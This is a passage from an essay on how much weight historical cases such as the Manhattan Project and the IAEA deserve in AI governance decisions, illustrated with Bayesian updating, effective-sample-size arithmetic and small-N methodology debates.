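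Scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI is useful across the economy, but many still borrow nuclear concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters each power from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues combine an arms-race model with a patent-race model and find that investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

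The most popular model for international AI institutions is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most works that discuss it also stress its limits. It has had trouble enforcing its rules, and software is far harder to monitor than uranium. Several therefore suggest combining features of different bodies. Hatz found the most optimism about domestic safety rules. Researchers in this area want developers to prove that risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear regulators already require, and they look to the nuclear industry for models of liability and accident reporting.

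Hatz argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are useful even if the two aren't alike. They supply concepts for thinking about strategy, provide warnings about what won't work, and make radical proposals respectable, because governments once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international body. I find this convincing for the concepts and the proposals, because a concept doesn't depend on a causal claim and a precedent for a radical idea only has to have happened.

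Warnings drawn from history need the same checks as claims about the Manhattan Project's success. "The Baruch Plan failed because it favoured the United States, so a lopsided AI treaty will fail too" makes a causal claim about 1946 and then assumes that the effect carries over. Hatz says that learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is valuable in itself, but this is true only for someone who already knows why the policy worked. Her sample also leans towards works that found the analogy useful, because she included only those that set out to draw insights for AI from the nuclear domain and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory.

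The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, makes a more basic complaint, that historical analogies comfort people more than they inform them. In his account, uncertain people turn to history and come back with a story that has a reassuring end, even if nobody states it, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of their arms race. He thinks this obscures the possibility that the present situation is new. He finds the novelty in political economy. Ascetic scientists built the bomb on a government budget, while private fortunes and "jerry-rigged financial engineering" pay for AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

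Comfort can't be the only reason people compare AI to the bomb, since many cite the bomb to frighten their readers. But Tooze has noticed a real bias, a form of selection on the outcome, because everyone who writes about the nuclear arms race lives in a world where it has not ended in nuclear war. His best point also comes from the comparison he objects to. By comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, he found that stopping AI would hurt investors in a way that stopping the bomb would not, and the transport formula should include differences of this kind.

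Gibbons takes a position between Hatz and Tooze. She accepts the part of the analogy that concerns the danger of leaving such decisions to single individuals, and in support she notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. But she thinks analysts have examined three parts of the analogy too little, including the Manhattan Project framing. She also wants the US government to have the space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme is meant to make a technology arrive sooner, so the framing conflicts with that goal even if the history behind it is sound.

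One standard difference between AI and nuclear technology, that only nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, is weaker than it looks. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the IAEA historian Röhrlich, argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Governments drew it through years of negotiation, and settled for the controls that states would accept over the ones that were hardest to evade. They took more than a decade after 1945 to set up the IAEA. The lack of an agreed line in AI today is therefore closer to the nuclear situation of 1946 than to a permanent difference. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast by two nuclear specialists, concludes that the more urgent work in AI, as with nuclear weapons, is for countries to govern it at home before they try for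 international frameworks.

Comparing AI with several technologies is better than comparing it with one, because the conditions vary. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from the American policy research institute RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its conclusions are conditional, as the transport formula requires. If an AI system poses serious risks, takes a lot of resources and relies on physical assets that people can monitor, international control on the nuclear model may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the Internet's looser governance may be enough. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests the genetic engineering model and advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

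Vermeer's four technologies differ in at least six ways, including the resources they need, how much agreement there is about their risks, and whether their users are mostly public or private. By Fearon's formula, that gives 4 − 6 − 1 = −3 degrees of freedom, so the comparison alone can't establish which difference matters, and his recommendations rest heavily on judgement. One useful prediction from them is that the same AI system could move from the nuclear category to the genetic engineering one within a year of its release, once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

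### Copying an outcome and copying a mechanism

People can take either an outcome or a mechanism from a successful case. Someone who argues from the outcome, as in "the IAEA worked, so an IAEA for AI would work", assumes that every condition behind the result is also present in AI, without naming any of them. A mechanism claim, such as "inspections work where inspectors can count the dangerous material", describes how the result came about. It includes the condition it depends on, so someone who disagrees knows what to check.

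Testing that claim means asking what an AI inspector would count. The claim also assumes that the count limits the danger, as it does for nuclear weapons. A country with very little enriched uranium or plutonium can't have many bombs, whatever its scientists know.

| What inspectors might count | Can they count it? | Does the count limit the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes. They are physical, radioactive and hard to make | Yes. Every bomb needs a minimum amount |
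| Advanced AI chips | Partly. Few companies make them, but they emit no radiation to give them away | Partly. It limits how many large new models a country can train |
| Model weights | No. Anyone who has the file can copy it | No. One copy is enough to make more |
| Training methods | No. They are ideas | No |

Only the row for chips is promising for AI. Hatz's review describes two studies that focus on them. Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms agreements, thinks the difficulties in AI could be reduced to a level that arms controllers have handled before if governments focus on hardware and develop the technical methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on computing hardware, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. But they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of trained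 weights, which could undermine the controls, has no direct nuclear parallel.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the original GPT-4, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a third as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly three years later and scored 22 points higher on the index. An inspector who set a computing limit just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed a far more capable model in 2026. Better bomb designs also reduced the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody knows the minimum amount of computing for a given AI capability.

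The mechanism therefore carries over in part. Counting chips could probably help verify an agreement not to train models above a certain size for the next few years, as long as the parties kept lowering the limit. It could not verify that a country doesn't have a particular model. An IAEA for AI might still be worth building, but it would have to do a different job from the IAEA's.

A proposed mechanism still needs evidence, because people can be wrong about why nuclear inspections worked. The states that accepted inspections may simply have been the ones that didn't want bombs, in which case counting uranium deserves less of the credit. Researchers can study this by looking at many inspected countries, but the bare claim that inspections worked gives them no explanation to test.

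### Checking the conditions one by one

Listing differences between AI and the bomb is easy, and a long list is weak evidence, because any two cases differ in countless ways. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to name "threats" to a generalisation, which makes them look prudent, and seldom name the assumptions that would justify it, which would expose them to criticism. They ask for the assumptions. In their diagrams, a researcher marks each mechanism that might differ between the two settings, and every unmarked one is a claim that it works the same way in both. An analyst can do the same on paper in three steps:

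1. List the conditions that the historical effect depended on, using evidence from inside the case and from other cases.
2. Mark each one as holding for AI, failing or doubtful, at the level it would have with the proposed policy in place.
3. For each doubtful one, write down what evidence would settle it.

The table applies this to the claim that a crash programme would bring AGI forward by several years and give the United States as long a lead as it had with the atomic bomb.

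| Condition in 1942–45 | Situation in AI | Mark | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builders could tell when they had finished | No agreed test for AGI | Doubtful | A written test that independent experts accept before the programme starts |
| Little would have happened without the programme | Four companies plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 | Fails | |
| Rivals had to build their own factories | Rivals match released models within months | Fails for released models, doubtful for secret ones | The lag between a company's unreleased models and its rivals' best, and a record of thefts |
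| The government kept the product | Companies sell their models | Doubtful | The programme's rules on release, and who pays if nothing is for sale |
| The basic science was in place | Fast progress without a settled theory | Doubtful | Whether forecasts of what more computing will achieve, made in advance, come true |

If a condition fails, the four years saved in the 1940s are no guide to the time saved now, though the programme could still have an effect. The case for it would then have to rest on evidence other than the Manhattan Project, such as evidence that companies are wasting computing power by duplicating each other's work.

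## Deciding how much one case should count

A historical case can fail some of these checks and still deserve some weight. Someone voting on whether to fund a national AI programme needs to know how much, and probability theory offers a way to work this out. The inputs in the calculations below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, but the calculations show which inputs matter.

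### Updating a belief after one success

Take the claim that national crash programmes speed up a technology by years. An analyst who has no idea whether it is true might give it a 50% chance, which statisticians call her *prior*. She then learns that one such programme reached its goal on time. Suppose this was 90% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false, because some goals are within reach however people organise the work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

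> (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 64%

The 0.45 is the chance that the claim is true and the programme succeeds, and the 0.70 is the chance that the programme succeeds whether or not the claim is true.

The *likelihood ratio* gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Multiplying the analyst's starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%.

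If she heard about the programme because it succeeded, the second figure should be higher, because famous programmes are mostly successes whether or not the claim is true. At 80%, the ratio drops to 1.125 and her belief rises only to 53%. If the person who told her would never have mentioned a failure, both figures are 100% and her belief should stay at 50%. To reach 95%, she would need five independent successes at a ratio of 1.8, or 25 at 1.125.

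If a success would raise her belief, a failure has to lower it. On the original figures, a failure was 10% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false, so it would cut her belief from 50% to 17%. Before she looks, she has a 70% chance of ending at 64% and a 30% chance of ending at 17%, which average out to the 50% she started with.

Kuiken's two successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, would together raise a belief of 50% to 76%. Adding the Soviet Moon programme, which failed, lowers it to 39%. The drop is so large because the 90% figure implies that crash programmes rarely fail, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that only three of the eight programmes listed earlier succeeded. If success were instead 45% likely when the claim is true and 25% likely when it is false, the ratio for a success would still be 1.8, but the same three cases would leave her belief at 70%.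 A failure therefore counts much less against the claim that crash programmes improve the odds than against the claim that they work.

### Forecasting the next programme

A policymaker also wants to know how many years the next programme would save. That depends on *between-case variation*, which is how much the true effect of the same treatment differs from one case to another. The forecast needs three inputs, each with a standard deviation, meaning a typical distance from the average:

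- **The average effect of crash programmes.** Before seeing any case, the analyst's best guess is 0 years saved, give or take 2, because some programmes may waste time.
- **The measured effect in one case.** Historians estimate that one programme saved 5 years, with an error of 1 year.
- **Between-case variation.** The true effects of different programmes typically differ from the average by 2 years.

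Independent errors add up as squares, so the steps are as follows:

1. The case's result can differ from the average through real variation and through measurement error. Together these come to 2² + 1² = 5.
2. The weight on the case is 2² / (2² + 5) = 4/9, or 0.44. The 2² on top is the analyst's uncertainty about the average.
3. Her new estimate of the average effect is 0.44 × 5 = 2.2 years.
4. Her remaining uncertainty about the average, still squared, is 4 × 5 / 9 = 2.2.
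5. A new programme will differ from the average as well, so the uncertainty in the forecast is √(2.2 + 2²), or 2.5 years.

The same steps with other inputs give the other rows of this table.

| Between-case variation | Measurement error | Weight on the case | Forecast for a new programme | Chance that it saves no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.44 | 2.2 years, give or take 2.5 | 19% |
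| 0.5 years | 1 year | 0.76 | 3.8 years, give or take 1.1 | Under 0.1% |
| 2 years | None | 0.50 | 2.5 years, give or take 2.4 | 15% |

The last row shows that knowing exactly how much time the old programme saved hardly improves the forecast. Another decade of research in the Manhattan Project's archives could settle how much time the project saved, but would do little to improve a forecast about AI, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between programmes.

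One case can't show which variation is right, because a single result has no spread. The result of 5 years is about twice as probable with a variation of 2 as with 0.5, but only because the analyst's first guess was zero. If she had first guessed 5 years, the same result would be about 1.3 times as probable with the smaller variation.

To measure how much an effect varies between cases, researchers need a treatment that has happened many times. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2019) uses one from family size. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and since a child's sex is close to random, this is a natural experiment. The paper repeats it with 142 census samples from around the world. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points, but the effect was close to zero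 in much of sub-Saharan Africa and larger in richer countries. A standard test of whether the effect was the same everywhere gave a score of 13,998, compared with about 141 expected from chance alone.

They then used each sample to predict the effect in the others. When two samples differed by a standard deviation in education or income (about $10,000 a head for income), the prediction was typically off by 5 to 10 points, or one to two times the average effect. Family size depends heavily on culture, so this may be a harder test than most. But the treatment was identical everywhere, whereas no two crash programmes have been the same.

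Dehejia and colleagues found that when two samples were similar, the error in predicting one from the other was close to zero on average, and that the single best-matched sample gave more accurate predictions than the average of all the samples. One well-chosen case can therefore be a good guide. But they knew which similarities mattered only because they had so many samples to learn from, and their predictions stayed unsteady until they had 54. Geographical distance, an obvious measure of similarity, was not a significant guide to how well data from one country predicted family sizes in another.

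Most researchers have far fewer settings than that. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) asked what microcredit experiments in six countries could reveal about a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. The countries differed in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. With squares and interactions, these three variables make nine terms. Six countries supply at most five independent comparisons, so the effects of at least four combinations of those terms remain unknown. Surveying more borrowers in the same six countries would not reveal them.

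Crash programmes have the same problem. Suppose a programme with both a fixed goal and a government customer saved 1.2 years more than one with neither. An analyst can't tell from this comparison alone how much time a new programme with a fixed goal but private customers would save. The goal might account for all of the difference, none of it, or more than all of it if government buying slowed things down. If the analyst assumes that neither feature can change the result by more than a year, the new programme would save between 0.2 and 1 year more than the one with neither. That range depends on the assumption as much as on the two programmes, so Boyarsky and colleagues advise researchers to add such assumptions one at a time and report how each one changes the range.

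### Why three cases may count as one and a half

The obvious remedy is to find more cases. Someone who cites divided Germany can add Korea, and then China and Taiwan, which came under rival governments in 1949. In all three, the non-communist side ended up richer per head. But all three share a Cold War cause, so they are not independent. A formula that statisticians use for clustered data gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

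> n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Here the correlation measures how far the cases' results move together for reasons other than the treatment. It is 0 for unrelated cases and 1 for exact copies. If it is 0.5, the three cases count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent cases. Three independent cases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise a belief from 50% to 85%, but 1.5 cases would raise it only to about 71%.

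The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and three cases are too few to estimate it. It is mainly useful for deciding which case to study next. A fourth Cold War partition, such as Vietnam between 1954 and 1975, would raise the effective number of cases only from 1.5 to 1.6, and even 100 partitions would count as slightly less than two. An unrelated case would add a full 1. China after 1978 is related to the partitions, but it may be worth more than another one because the Communist Party stayed in power while it let markets grow, which separates two parts of the compound treatment.

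Studying the same countries for longer doesn't solve the problem either. Extra years often add little information, because institutions differ a lot between countries but hardly change from year to year (Western and Jackman, 1994, *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*).

Studies can also depend on one another. Many of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed draw on the same few episodes, such as the Baruch Plan. If each pair of conclusions had a correlation of 0.9, the 43 works would count as about 1.1 independent studies.

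### The dispute over small samples

Social scientists have argued for decades about whether a handful of cases can support a general conclusion. *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, is the best-known attack on the practice. It examines two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century. In the method of agreement, a researcher looks for what several successes have in common, as Kuiken does when he points to contracts with industry. In the method of difference, a researcher looks for what separates a success from an otherwise similar failure, for example by comparing Apollo with the Soviet Moon programme.

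Lieberson argued that researchers can draw causal conclusions from a few cases in this way only if they make four assumptions:

- The cause always produces its effect, instead of making it more likely.
- Nobody has misclassified or mismeasured anything.
- The outcome has only one cause.
- Causes don't interact, so none of them works only in the presence of another.

He thought these assumptions were normally wrong about social life. The assumption that causes always work is the most harmful. Suppose crash programmes succeed 90% of the time and ordinary ones 50%. A researcher who compares one of each has only a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) of seeing the crash programme succeed and the ordinary one fail, so more often than not the comparison won't show that crash programmes are far better.

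Dropping the assumption that a cause always produces its effect can also rescue a theory. Geddes had criticised Theda Skocpol's argument that threats from abroad help to cause social revolutions. In *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), the political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon replied that the criticism holds if threats have to cause revolutions every time, but that Geddes's own data support Skocpol if threats only make revolutions more likely.

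By Fearon's formula, one case has too few degrees of freedom to test anything. The psychologist Donald Campbell defended the single case in 1975 by counting tests instead of cases, because a good theory makes many predictions about one case and each of them can fail. For example, if fear of Germany drove the Manhattan Project from start to finish, work should have slowed once Germany was beaten, but it did not. Business researchers later turned this idea into a technique. The 2016 chapter *Building in Degrees of Freedom Analysis in Case Study Research* describes using it to compare how well four theories of group decision-making fit what happened inside organisations.

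Lieberson later moved towards Campbell's position. In *Implication Analysis*, he and Horwich advise researchers to derive as many consequences of a theory as they can and check each one, an approach based partly on early research on smoking and lung cancer. But they say that one or two cases may not be enough to judge a theory about probabilities. When a theory fits one country well, they want researchers to choose further countries at random from a published list of those with suitable data, which would guard against picking only favourable ones.

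The two-level forecast helps explain why both sides have a point. Many tests inside one case reduce measurement error, the uncertainty about what happened in that case. Lieberson's objection is mostly about between-case variation, which remains even when measurement error is zero, as the table showed. Tests inside a case can reduce that variation only indirectly, by revealing which conditions mattered so that analysts can compare programmes that share them.

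Western and Jackman took a third position. They argued that with few cases the conclusion often depends on what the researcher believed beforehand, so researchers should state their priors openly. They re-examined a dispute about why unionisation rates differ between democracies. Michael Wallerstein thought the main reason was the size of the workforce, since large workforces are harder to organise. John Stephens thought it was economic concentration, the extent to which a few big firms dominate. With only 20 countries, the two explanations were almost impossible to separate, because countries with large workforces nearly always had low concentration (the correlation was −0.92).

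They ran the analysis once with each man's prior. Under both, doubling the workforce cut union membership by between 3 and 4 percentage points, and the range of likely values excluded zero. The effect of concentration depended on the prior. With Stephens's, a rise in concentration equal to the whole American level added about 9 points, with a 90% range of 1 to 17. With Wallerstein's, it added 5 points, with a range of −16 to 25. Dropping Italy weakened nearly all of these results, and with vaguer priors it left the direction of both effects uncertain.

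Priors don't decide everything, since one of the two conclusions held up under either prior. With a single case, though, they nearly do. Suppose a sceptic gives the claim about crash programmes a 10% chance and an enthusiast gives it 80%. After one success with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the sceptic is at 17% and the enthusiast at 88%, so the gap between them has grown from 70 points to 71. Ten independent successes would bring both above 97%, but there haven't been ten independent projects like the Manhattan Project.

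### When one case should count heavily

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of the first working nuclear reactor. The neutron count climbed, and when they put the rod back it fell. One reactor was enough to convince people that the chain reaction was real. The effect was large and immediate, nothing else could plausibly have caused it, and the physicists understood the mechanism and could observe it. Uranium-235 atoms are also all alike, so the variation between cases was close to zero.

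Each of these features makes the evidence improbable if the claim is false. If the evidence is 90% likely when the claim is true and 1% likely when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 90. One such case would raise a belief from 50% to 99%, and the sceptic's from 10% to 91%.

Lieberson and Horwich reprint ten criteria that two demographers, Máire Ní Bhrolcháin and Tim Dyson, drew up for judging causes of population change. By these criteria, a causal claim is stronger when the effect follows soon after the cause, when the effect is absent wherever the cause is absent, and when people would have predicted its direction beforehand. The demographers treat evidence of a mechanism as essential, and add that rival explanations are easier to rule out when an effect is large and distinctive. Repetition in other settings helps, but they don't require it, because some causes occur only once.

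The claim that the Manhattan Project brought the atomic bomb forward does well by these criteria, because the bomb came quickly and the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford show how the project sped it up. An analyst can be close to certain of that claim and may still be very unsure how much time a similar programme would save in AI, because industry and politics, unlike uranium atoms, differ from case to case.

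A single case can count heavily when a decision depends only on what is possible. Soviet spying at Los Alamos, for example, is enough reason to plan for leaks from a secret AI project, even though it doesn't show how often such projects leak.

### When a strategist says that history is all we have

Strategists have to decide now and cannot run a hundred national AI programmes to see how they do, but they can use evidence other than history. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as tools to use together. It draws on cases in which oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding policy, but states that AI companies need not follow the same path or have the same motives.

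Weak evidence is also a reason to prefer steps that a government can reverse. Suppose a full national programme would do 10 units of good if the claim about crash programmes is true and 10 units of harm if it is false. A one-year trial would cost 1 unit and show whether the claim is true, so the government could stop if it is false.

| Belief in the claim | Expected value of the full programme now | Expected value of the trial first |
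|---|---|---|
| 64% | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 53% | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The trial is better in both rows, and its advantage is larger where the evidence is weaker. A real trial would be less conclusive and so less valuable, and the loss from a year's delay might be far more than 1 unit. At a belief of 64%, the full programme becomes the better choice once the combined loss from the trial and the delay exceeds 3.6 units. People who expect a rival to use the year to pull ahead may well put the loss above that, so they should first check whether the rival is really racing. Some steps are also harder to undo than they look. A government can cancel a programme, but if it has publicly announced a race, a rival may have started its own in response.

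Another rule is to **act on what several kinds of evidence support**. The political scientists George and Bennett describe structured comparison, a method in which researchers ask the same questions of every case. Scholars devised it partly to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single analogy. Combining different kinds of evidence helps even more than comparing cases, because they are less likely to share the same errors. If a historical case has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and an independent technical study has a ratio of 2, together they raise a probability from 50% to 78%. A second book on the Manhattan Project would add much less, since it would rely on mostly the same records as the first.

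By this rule, the case for a crash programme in AI is weak. The atomic bomb project supports it, but existing private investment in AI suggests that a national programme would change much less than the one begun in 1942 did. Monitoring AI chips has broader support, because the record of nuclear inspections and the structure of the chip industry both support it, even if better training methods keep weakening any limit on chips.

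Officials can also **say in advance what would change the plan**. Before a trial that pools competing companies' chips and researchers, they might commit in writing to expand it if the joint team beats the companies' best models on secret test questions within a year, and to end it if the team doesn't or if a rival obtains the team's models. Analysts can do the same with history by writing down how likely success would be if the claim were true and if it were false, before they look up how a programme ended. Otherwise, it is easy to decide afterwards that a failure doesn't count because the managers were incompetent.

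The plan also needs a review date, because the best comparison can change. Hatz notes that early studies of the nuclear analogy often looked at the 1940s, when scientists were still working out what the technology could do, while more recent ones look at the inspections, regulation and arms-control treaties that came later. She suggests the most relevant comparison may be shifting faster than researchers can study it. An official who chose a model from 1942 when the trial began might find a year later that the closer parallel is the 1960s, when several countries had the bomb and governments were negotiating to stop its spread.
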